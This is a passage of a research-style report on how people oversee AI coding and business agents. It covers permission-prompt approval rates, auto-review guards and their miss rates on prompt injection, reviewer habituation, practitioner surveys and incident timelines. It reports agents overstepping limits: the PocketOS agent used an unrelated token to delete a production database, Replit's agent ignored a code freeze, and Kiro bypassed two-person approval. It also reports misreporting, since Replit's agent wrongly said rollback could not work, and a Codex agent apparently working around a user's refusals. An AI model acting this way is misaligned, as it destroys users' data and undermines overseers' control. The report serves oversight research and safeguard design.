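All three approve 97% of prompts. Even if users caught dangerous commands at the same 13.6% rate as Anthropic's paid testers, anywhere from zero to 22% of commands could be dangerous. Data on how long users look at each prompt would be more informative, since nobody can read a long command in half a second.

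The rejected plans show that users do object, but a plan gives them more to object to than a single step does. If users had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each step, they would reject 39% of 16-step plans. Plans also concern matters that users prefer to decide themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of the decisions on how to do it. Permission prompts mostly concern how the agent does the work.

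Users' settings are better evidence that they want fewer prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that allows certain shell commands without a prompt, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Many of these rules give the agent nearly unlimited permission to run code. Anthropic reports that 5% of users permit any shell command and another 43% permit an interpreter such as Python, which can run any program. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. About 48% of active users have given the agent this permission if the percentages cover all active users, and about 24% have if they cover only those with a rule.

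*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command that begins with "python".

These settings limit how many dangerous actions prompts can stop, however carefully people read the prompts. If dangerous actions are equally common in all Claude Code sessions, and users catch 13.6% of them in the three-quarters of sessions that start with prompts turned on, the prompts stop about 10% of dangerous actions overall. Allow rules reduce that figure further.

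### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared how much harm occurred with and without auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file would score 0, deleting rows from a production database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

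Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher in manual sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

However, rates among flagged sessions may differ from rates among all sessions. If the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would appear in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. Anthropic does not report how often the pipeline flagged each kind of session, or the number of sessions. With 100 in each group, about six manual sessions and two auto mode sessions would be harmful, a difference that could easily be chance, whereas with 1,000 in each group it could not.

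The grading model may also have had an undetected bias towards auto mode. It had to judge whether the user had asked for an action, and most of the examined mistakes by auto mode's classifier were about consent. If the two models misjudge consent in the same way, the grader would count some of the classifier's misses as authorised actions rather than unintended harm.

Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional. Those who switched it on may have worked on less sensitive systems or known the tool better. The manual group may have included harm that no user approved, because an allow rule can let a command run without a prompt. Auto mode disables the broadest of these rules, which could explain part of the gap. Self-selection also makes it harder to interpret Anthropic's finding that auto mode users in Team and Enterprise organisations ship about 25% more pull requests,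 because heavy users may be more likely to adopt the mode.

Anthropic could now run a better comparison, because on 14 August 2026 it began making auto mode the default for new sessions on some plans, while Enterprise customers still had to choose it. If serious harm per session fell more where the default changed than where it didn't, users' own choices would be a much less likely explanation for the difference.

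### How supervision changes with experience

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions individually and interrupt the agent in a larger share of turns, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A turn starts when the agent begins to work and ends when it finishes, it asks a question or the user stops it.

| Behaviour | New users | Experienced users |
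|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no manual approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (about 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users interrupt agents nearly twice as often as new users, but still let 91% of turns run without interruption. Anthropic interprets the increase as a change in how users oversee agents. New users approve each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase as slight.

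Most interruptions also have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000, users corrected the agent or gave it missing technical context in 32% of cases, and stepped in because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. If the 32% applies to experienced users, they correct the agent or give it missing context in about 3% of turns. Anthropic's list of common reasons, which covers only about two-thirds of interruptions, does not include stopping a dangerous action.

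The two trends also do not show that the people who turned off approval are the ones monitoring the agent. Both rates cover all interactive sessions, so one group could have stopped approving actions while another started interrupting more. Anthropic notes that the trends may also reflect experienced users taking on harder tasks that need more input, and new users starting with a default setting that requires approval. The heaviest users may also have been different from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day.

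Among Anthropic's own employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that people intervene less when the agent works better. The finding that experienced users interrupt more often is compatible with this, because it is based on interruptions per turn and compares users with different levels of experience.

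How closely someone can watch also depends on how long the agent works. The median turn takes about 45 seconds, which a person can easily follow. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. At 4 seconds a step, a 45-minute turn contains about 675 steps, and few users are likely to watch them all.

Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops and sought approval before acting in 11%. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

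To study agents other than Claude Code, Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls that customers made through its API. A model classified 73% of them as involving a person in some way. The share was 67% for highly complex tasks and 87% for the simplest ones. Anthropic treats these estimates as upper bounds because the model sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If such calls were spread evenly, more than a quarter of 40-call runs would contain at least one. But they probably cluster in certain jobs. A quarter of the refund agent's calls release a payment or an email, while many coding runs may release nothing. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so the average is a poor guide to agents that handle money or deal with customers. Anthropic also could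 not tell real actions from simulated ones.

### Do reviewers of agents' code become less careful?

Coding agents often submit their finished work as a pull request, which a person reviews before it becomes part of the project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied how people's reviews changed as they gained experience with these requests. They used a public dataset from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. These people wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

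A reviewer can approve a pull request, request changes or only comment. Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later period and report these rates:

| Review outcome | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |

The fall in requested changes was probably smaller than this. The paper gives the same two figures for the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience, where they fit the surrounding data. Averaging the rates of requested changes separately for the first five tenths and the last five gives about 8.9% and 6.7%. The same calculation for approvals gives 29.3% and 36.7%, close to the published values.

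About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last.

To test whether one improving agent could explain the trend, Yu and colleagues looked at people who had reviewed several agents. Approval rates rose by similar amounts for Codex (9.4 percentage points), GitHub Copilot (9.8) and Devin (8.7), which suggests that the reviewers changed. Cursor's rate fell by 10.3 points, but that figure comes from only ten reviewers. The whole check used 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and Yu and colleagues call it underpowered. Across all 400 reviewers, the increases varied more, at 9.1 points for Copilot, 3.8 for Devin and 1.8 for Codex, and only Copilot's was clearly above zero.

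In the same projects, the approval rate for agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while the rate for human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers did not become more lenient in general. They may have come to trust agents too much, or the agents' code may have improved. The similar increases across all four agents do not rule out better code, because all four received updates during 2025.

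The decline in comments is also consistent with either habituation or better code. Yu and colleagues regard it as evidence of habituation because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code gives reviewers less to criticise, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if reviewers read every line.

Approval followed a reviewer's own experience more closely than the date, which is the paper's best argument against improved code as the explanation. In separate models for 343 reviewers, approval increased with experience for 65% and with the date for 46%. But the two are hard to separate because each reviewer's experience grows over time. Some reviewers probably also write the agents' instructions, and they may have learned to ask for better code.

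The median time between a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. This includes waiting, so it does not show whether people spent more or less time reading. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, which they consider a crucial limitation. Researchers could partly address this gap by tracking how often projects later reversed or repaired approved code. If the share of faulty approvals rose with a reviewer's experience, declining scrutiny would be a much more convincing explanation.

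### Error rates of guards in production

Pal and colleagues report that Uber's guard for requests and replies has a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate below 2% in production across several agents. The false-allow rate includes both harmful requests and those outside the agent's purpose, such as asking a ride-booking assistant for medical advice, so it does not show how often the guard misses harmful requests alone.

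To label real traffic, a stronger model judges whether each sampled interaction is permitted, without seeing the guard's decision. Reviewers then independently settle the cases where the model and the guard disagree, and a sample of those where they agree. An attack that deceives both the model and the guard appears as an agreement, so a smaller sample of agreements leaves more of these shared mistakes hidden. Pal and colleagues give no sample size or period for the production rates.

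The denominator of the production rates is also unclear. In the benchmark, the false-allow rate is a share of the requests that the guard should have blocked. If the production figure were instead a share of all requests, it would be much less impressive, because a guard that allowed everything would score only 1% if one request in 100 were bad.

The guard did worse in the offline test that Uber used to choose the guard's model, where the chosen model approved 15% of adversarial requests and 5% of ordinary requests outside the agent's purpose. Real attacks may be simpler than those in the test, and Uber may have improved the guard's instructions since. A different denominator could also explain much of the gap.

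The system rejects prompts above a size limit before the guard reads them, which affected 2.1% of production traffic. Pal and colleagues do not say whether the agent then refuses these requests or handles them unchecked. If it refuses them and most are legitimate, these refusals alone would bring the share of wrongly blocked requests above 1%.

The production rates also exclude most of what an agent does, because the guard does not inspect tool calls between the user's request and the final reply. Pal and colleagues do not claim full protection against instructions hidden in documents or attacks spread over several messages. If this guard monitored the refund agent, it would check the manager's reasonable instruction and the closing message listing five settled claims, but not the €180 payment.

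OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, have published figures on safeguards that check individual actions. In OpenAI's system, a separate agent reviews Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes a similar reviewer at Cursor.

| | Codex, used inside OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that the guard reviews | 720 of 10,000 | A small share |
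| Reviewed actions that it blocks | 7 of 720 (1%) | About 4% |
| How often the user has to step in | 3 times in 10,000 actions | At least once in about 7% of chats |

OpenAI presents its counts as an illustration and notes that the ratios depend on the sandbox and the kind of work. With manual approval, all 720 actions would have interrupted the user. After four of the seven blocks, Codex found a safer way to continue without help.

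Block rates, like users' approval rates, do not show which decisions were correct. Trębacz and colleagues also found that the Codex reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% may include false blocks and dangerous actions that the users overlooked. A harmful action counted as a success if both the user and the reviewer approved it.

OpenAI's published miss rates come from tests, mostly with synthetic cases. The reviewer missed 9.7% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 0.7% of prompt injection cases in three categories of attack. When the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate for prompt injection was 9.8%, although OpenAI considers many of the missed cases too minor to block.

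Cursor tested its reviewer on synthetic cases and 6,122 labelled actions from internal use, but Gomes and McPeak report no error rates. Neither company's account gives a miss rate for real use or a human approval rate to compare with Anthropic's 97%.

Public records of agent sessions could eventually let outsiders check such figures. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects logs of coding agent sessions from developers who agree to share them. By September 2026 it contained about 2 million tool calls from more than 700 public code repositories. Researchers could label a random sample of these calls as acceptable or unacceptable and compare how often users stopped each kind. However, developers who share their sessions may supervise agents more carefully than others, and public repositories exclude most companies' internal systems.

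## What practitioners report in interviews and surveys

Usage records show that people approve nearly all permission prompts, but not why. Interviews and surveys can reveal their reasons, their workarounds and the pressure they work under. These methods cannot show how often people miss errors, because people can't report errors they never noticed. If the refund shop's manager approved the €180 payment without spotting the mistake, she could honestly tell an interviewer that she reads every prompt and has never approved a wrong refund.

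### How companies limit agents in production

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied agents that companies had built for their own staff or customers. They interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025, starting with their own professional contacts. They also ran a survey from late July to late October, distributed through a conference, a meetup, an online course and social media. Of the 306 valid responses, they analysed the 86 that concerned systems in production or pilot use.

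In 68% of these systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before it needs a person, and in 47% it takes at most four. Every question was optional, and only 60 people answered this one.

The question was how many steps can run before the system requires "user input", which covers more than safety checks. If the refund shop's manager had to approve each payment, her agent would make at most eight calls between prompts and would belong to the 68%. An agent that looks up three documents, answers an employee's question and waits for the next one would also belong to the 68%, although nobody reviews its steps.

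The interviews suggest that many teams keep runs short on purpose. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. The full survey, which includes prototypes, contains more systems that run for tens of steps or without limit. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams restrict their agents before release. Alternatively, agents with short tasks may be easier to release.

These figures are about a year old, and no later survey appears to have repeated the question. The closest newer result is from *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study in which 40% of 107 software practitioners said they let agents run with little active monitoring. The two results do not establish a trend, because the practitioners in the newer study use coding agents, whereas Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents for many purposes. The newer result also does not measure the number of steps.

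Pan and colleagues asked which methods gave people confidence in their deployed system's outputs, and respondents could choose several. Of the 31 who answered, 23 (74%) chose a method that involves people, 16 chose evaluation by a model and 13 chose fixed rules. The paper reports that 74% of deployed systems rely primarily on human evaluation, but the question did not establish which method mattered most. The human methods also included adversarial testing, so 74% is not the share of systems in which a person checks each result.

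At one company covered in the interviews, the agent recommends how to fix a technical fault and engineers carry out the repair. All the interviewed teams that use a model to grade outputs combine it with human review. Some send low-confidence outputs to experts and check a random sample of the rest.

Many teams avoid having to undo harmful actions by not letting the agent take them. Six give their agents read-only access, and three run theirs only in a sandbox or simulation. Another team gives its agent the same access rights as the user, but reported that agents can get around these limits when tools and documents have conflicting permissions.

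These arrangements are workable, but the study can't show that they made the systems reliable, because it covers only agents that reached users. Abandoned projects may have had the same limits.

### Which work can wait

Most of these systems have time for checks. Of 53 respondents, 66% could accept a delay of minutes or longer between a request and the final result. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had work that could wait, such as preparing insurance approvals for clinicians or helping engineers sort through technical incidents. Some of their agents process requests in hourly or overnight batches. Teams compared the agent with the person who would otherwise do the job, so even a five-minute answer seemed fast.

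The other five teams needed answers immediately. Two of them build voice agents, which have to keep up with human conversation, and both named delay as their greatest difficulty.

With the SAFETY SENTRY guard checking every call, the 40-step run from the earlier calculations would take about 223 seconds, still within a five-minute limit. In a phone conversation, one check by the same guard would add a second and a half of silence for the caller.

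Only 4 of 27 respondents said delay was serious enough to block deployment or become the top priority afterwards. Teams whose agents were too slow may have given up before the survey, which would make delay look less important than it is. But the answers were similar when Pan and colleagues included prototypes.

### How developers answer permission requests

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others about the patterns they had found. Half of the interviewees worked in Sweden and the rest in Brazil, China, the Netherlands and Australia. Thirteen worked for large companies, and 12 used Claude Code. The 107 survey respondents who went on to the questions about permissions gave these answers:

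| Attitude | Request or condition | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to allow | Read-only access | 98% |
| More likely to allow | Agent works in an isolated environment | 82% |
| More likely to allow | Access has clear limits | 81% |
| Less likely to allow | Deleting files | 69% |
| Less likely to allow | Request does not fit the task | 67% |
| Would never allow | Access to sensitive data | 62% |
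| Would never allow | Administrator rights | 56% |
| Would never allow | Deleting files | 23% |

People judge a request partly by what it could damage and partly by whether it makes sense for the task. They have to read the request to judge whether it makes sense, but only 48% said they read requests carefully. About a third skim them, and a fifth approve them by default.

Even the 48% figure measures only what people intend to do. Anthropic's paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, though some of them would probably have called themselves careful too. The share of people who appear careful also depends on how researchers phrase the question, since 70% in the same 2026 survey said they pay close attention to permissions.

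The interviews are more useful for explaining why attention declines. One person was concerned about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another had three hours to deliver a piece of work, so he let the agent generate it, tested that it ran and shipped it without reading it. A third complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a fast tool. In the survey, 34% of respondents said they had become less careful over time. The true share may be higher, because people don't always notice this change in themselves.

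These accounts matter for harnesses that learn from a user's past decisions. *Hedwig* (2026) presents one such system, which adjusts how often a coding agent checks in with the developer. If the refund manager approves 30 payments in a row on a busy Friday, such a system might infer that she no longer wants prompts about refunds, when she was just in a hurry. The researchers who ran the permission interviews warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. A harness could instead ask her at a quieter time which refunds she wants to see.

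Asking people to write rules in advance may not solve the problem either. More than half of the survey respondents wanted finer control over what agents can access. But in an earlier experiment that the researchers cite, participants who could set standing rules mostly chose "ask", which left the decision until the agent was running.

### Permission for what can be undone

Before allowing an action, several interviewees considered whether they could reverse it. One was wary of all deletions and preferred to do them himself, but relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes. The researchers recommend that permission prompts state whether the harness can roll the action back, and how. Irreversible actions could then carry a stronger warning.

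A "can be restored" message would help only if it is true when the agent acts. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, agents sometimes went ahead after a backup service had failed. A user who sees the message may approve a deletion they would otherwise have refused, so the harness should confirm that a usable copy exists before showing the message.

Developers also mention reversibility when they explain what would make them delegate more. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59% of developers' answers to a question about giving coding agents more autonomy called for agents with clear limits, visible actions or reversible effects. 34% of these answers were about limits, compared with only 11% of the answers to another open question in the same survey. As with attention to permissions, the wording of a question strongly affects how important a concern appears.

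### When an agent does more than the user wanted

Some interviewees complained about agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project, but it changed other projects too. Another gave an agent full permission, and it created extra files and edited the project's introductory document.

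Narrower permissions would have prevented the first problem but would help less with the second, because an agent that may write code in a folder can usually write other files there as well. These edits are wrong only because the user did not request them, and a fixed rule about folders does not take the request into account. Guards that compare actions with the request can catch such edits, although Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of this kind of overreach in its March test. A list of changed files, such as the one YoloFS produces after each command, would at least make the extra edits easier to find and undo.

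A refusal can also be ambiguous. One interviewee rejected several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and continued by other means. He believed it had worked around his refusals, but he could not tell whether it had broken any limit. The agent may have found an acceptable alternative, which is what Claude Code's auto mode encourages its agent to do after blocking an action.

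The researchers suggest letting users reject either a single action or a whole approach. In the refund run, "do not send this €180 payment" would still let the agent send two payments of €90. "Do not refund more than the price of the lamp" would also prevent that, if the harness enforced it.

### How developers supervise and start again

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers restricted agents beforehand, planned the work with them and reviewed the result, but rarely watched them in real time. One likely reason is that they gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly. They tended to notice trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long.

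In the 2026 survey, 69% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. This is compatible with the interviews, since someone who steps in once a month could give the same answer as someone who watches every run. The result suggests that people want to keep the option of stepping in.

Two developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that correcting an agent partway through a run was inefficient and unreliable. One of them instead stops the agent, rewrites the instruction and starts again. A restart, like a rollback, can lead the agent to resend messages or repeat payments. Corrections after the run also take time, because the agent may change unrelated code and the developer then has to review everything again.

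Developers take shortcuts to save time. Some treat a sensible plan as evidence that the agent followed it, and some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows the risk of relying on passing tests. Participants repaired only 39% of the defects that passed the supplied checks, a figure that developers who use these shortcuts could not have reported themselves.

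Many developers would prefer fewer, better-timed checks. In a small survey for *Hedwig*, 11 of 21 experienced users wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their most common worry, which 13 shared, was that a subtle bug would pass review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, developers who found monitoring and interruptions more burdensome were more likely to say that they approved code they did not fully understand. The burden may lead to these approvals, but working on harder code could also explain both.

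Managers who use such surveys to measure supervision in their own company should check that the questions cover more than what the agent can do. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of eleven software teams, 32 of 33 respondents said that their agent could edit files, run commands or open changes for review. The answers don't show whether people used the agent for these tasks or how closely anyone supervised it. Four of the ten people who answered a more specific question about human control were unsure.

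### Whether organisations could stop an AI system

Few of these studies cover what happens once something has gone wrong. ISACA (2026), a professional association for auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 people in such roles about AI systems in general. 32% believed they could halt an AI system within an hour if a security incident required it, 7% said it would take longer, and 56% did not know. According to IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*, 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented shutdown process.

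An auditor may answer "don't know" about a procedure that the operations team practises regularly. It is still a problem if the person who discovers an incident doesn't know the procedure. ISACA sells training and credentials in AI security, so it benefits from results that show a lack of preparation.

Only 36% of respondents said that people approve most AI actions beforehand. Another 26% said that people review selected decisions afterwards, and 11% said that people intervene only after an alert. In the last case, even a shutdown within an hour may come late, because an agent that takes a step every four seconds could take 900 steps in that time.

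## Incident reports and the time to detection and repair

More than half of the respondents in ISACA's poll did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system. In the best-documented incident, an agent deleted a company's main database in nine seconds, and the company waited about two days to get its data back.

### PocketOS: a deletion in nine seconds

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The next day the founder, Jer Crane, published a long account on X. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes three steps:

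1. The agent ran into a credential that did not match, and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
2. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains.
3. It used the token to send Railway one deletion request. The volume held the production database, with customers' live data, and Railway deleted it immediately along with the backups stored on it.

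Crane says he publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. A missing database is much easier to notice than three wrong refunds, but even this quick detection came too late because the deletion was final after nine seconds. Only a safeguard that acted before the request, or a delay built into the deletion, could have helped.

PocketOS had written rules for the agent, and Cursor's own instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. The harness did not enforce either, so both depended on the model following them.

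Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. He says that PocketOS's token was the broadest kind, with access to the whole account, but concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. A token for the staging environment alone would probably have prevented the deletion. However, none of the ordinary tokens he lists is limited to one type of action, and Crane wanted this one only for managing domains.

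When someone deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the company kept the data for 48 hours. The agent used Railway's programming interface, where deletions took effect at once. With the same 48-hour window there, Crane could have cancelled the deletion ten minutes later. Railway has since added this window to the interface.

### What PocketOS got back

PocketOS restored the most recent backup Crane could reach, which was three months old, so on Saturday morning rental businesses had customers at the counter whose bookings were missing from the system. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild reservations from Stripe payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payments and emails had already left the system, so they survived the deletion and could be used for recovery. But Stripe was also still billing some newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored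 database.

Crane wrote his account more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Summaries based on what was known at that point describe the loss as permanent. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with a machine-written summary, reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

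Later accounts agree that Railway recovered the data:

- Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes a post by Crane, dated 27 April, which says that Railway had recovered the data. The article describes the recovery as apparently complete.
- Abdelwahab, writing on 28 April, says the customer was running again with "all their data".
- Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports confirmation from both Crane and Cooper on 29 April, but places Crane's announcement on Sunday 26 April. A difference in time zones could explain the two dates.

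As far as is known, then, the database was fully recovered. No outsider has audited the recovery, but Crane had little reason to exaggerate its success, since he had publicly attacked Railway and contacted lawyers. It is less clear how PocketOS combined the recovered database with the bookings its customers made over the weekend, or whether it still had to do the work on billing records that Crane had expected to take weeks.

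Railway could recover the data because it keeps separate copies at another site in case of disasters such as a data centre fire. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion request had also made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Cooper says his team restored the data 30 minutes after he and Crane got in touch directly. Most of the two days therefore went into reaching someone who knew the data could be recovered and was able to do it. Operators can shorten this delay by asking their hosting company in advance which copies it keeps and who can restore them.

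### Replit: a wrong answer about recovery

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was on the ninth day of a trial of Replit, a service whose agent builds software, when he found that the agent had deleted a live database. The database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but this too was only an instruction the agent could violate.

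Lemkin wrote on X that the agent told him rollback could not restore the database. He tried it anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the records by hand or given up on them. At PocketOS, the interface also made recovery look less likely than it was. After an incident, a person should test a restore on a copy before accepting that the data are gone.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan (Fortune, 2025). Separation is the most relevant to this incident because it protects live data even if the agent ignores a freeze.

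### Amazon's Kiro: permissions that came with the engineer

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) summarises reports about Kiro, an Amazon coding agent. In December 2025 an engineer at Amazon's cloud division assigned it to fix a bug. Kiro had the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to production systems. It deleted and recreated the environment, and a service in mainland China was unavailable for about 13 hours.

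In a public statement in February 2026, Amazon blamed user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. According to Amazon, the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in a single region. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also mention a second outage of this kind, but Amazon denied that it happened.

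The two accounts differ on whether the agent was to blame, but both describe access that was too broad. Amazon reasonably argues that a person could have made the same mistake, but the two-person rule was meant to catch such mistakes, and it did not apply when the agent acted with the engineer's permissions.

### A television season whose loss may not involve an agent

In October 2026 the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season. Aftonbladet estimated that several hundred days of work were lost, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*.

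According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4's explanation changed during the day. The channel first described a technical fault and said it knew nothing about AI being involved. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an AI agent had acted on its own, and said the main problem was that Mastiff's backup had failed. Her denial does not rule out that a person was using an AI tool. Later in the afternoon, TV4 said its investigation had found a human error at Mastiff and that AI was not the cause. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

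It is well established that the edit was lost, the backup failed and the raw footage survived. The agent's involvement is unconfirmed, because the claim rests on anonymous sources and TV4 denies it, although TV4's own news department at first repeated it, according to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*. Headlines that attribute the loss to an agent, such as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, therefore go further than the evidence, even with the word "reportedly".

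### Two incidents at OpenAI that took longer to trace

An agent's unauthorised access is often harder to notice than a deleted database. Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show how much longer a company can take to discover it.

The first was a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August incident report, the company concluded on 20 July, nine days after the breach began, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

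The other incident began on 18 June with access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it to the government on 10 September. The company took between six and eleven weeks to find out, then 10 to 40 days to report it.

### The timelines compared

| Case | Time to harm | Time to detection | Time to repair | What was lost | Safeguard that was absent or failed |
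|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | 9 seconds | Within 10 minutes | About two days, including 30 minutes after direct contact with Railway's chief executive | Three months of records at first, all later recovered according to Railway | Narrow token, delayed deletion, backups on a separate volume |
| Replit, July 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Records on about 2,400 executives and companies, later restored according to Lemkin | Separate production database; the freeze was only an instruction |
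| Kiro, December 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | About 13 hours | Use of one cloud service in mainland China | Two-person approval, bypassed through broad access |
| Television edit, October 2026 (agent's role denied) | Unknown | Unknown | Ongoing; premiere moved to 2027 | Finished edit, several hundred days of work | Backup |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Unknown; the breach lasted from 11 to 13 July | At most 5 days for Hugging Face, 9 days for OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
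| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Unknown | 6 to 11 weeks | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

PocketOS is the only case with a nearly complete timeline, mostly because its founder published one within two days. Press reports usually give the size of a loss but seldom when someone first noticed it. Public databases of AI incidents add little of this missing information. Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out that the two largest record neither how many actions the agent took after the last human input nor whether anyone could undo the result.

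The known times also measure different things. The 13 hours for Kiro are the length of an outage, including the time taken to detect it. The two days for PocketOS run from the deletion of the data to its recovery, although customers had a partly working system before then.

### The 695 incidents coded at Carnegie Mellon

Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University took their cases from two public repositories, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for names of agent products, a tag that marks agents and certain words in titles. They then checked the 950 candidates against the original news reports and kept 695. They also examined 280 of the records the search had not returned and found 23 that belonged in the collection. If that sample is representative, the search missed about 230 relevant incidents.

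The researchers defined 12 ways in which the interaction between people and an agent can fail, and one incident could count under several. Four of these concern detection, intervention and repair:

| Failure | All 695 incidents | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it had further effects | 152 | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| The problem was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 60 | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
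| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| The people affected could not undo or correct the result | 42 | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

"Low autonomy" means that a person took part in each of the system's contributions. This group includes many products that would not count as agents here, such as chatbots and voice assistants. The high-autonomy group is closer to the refund agent.

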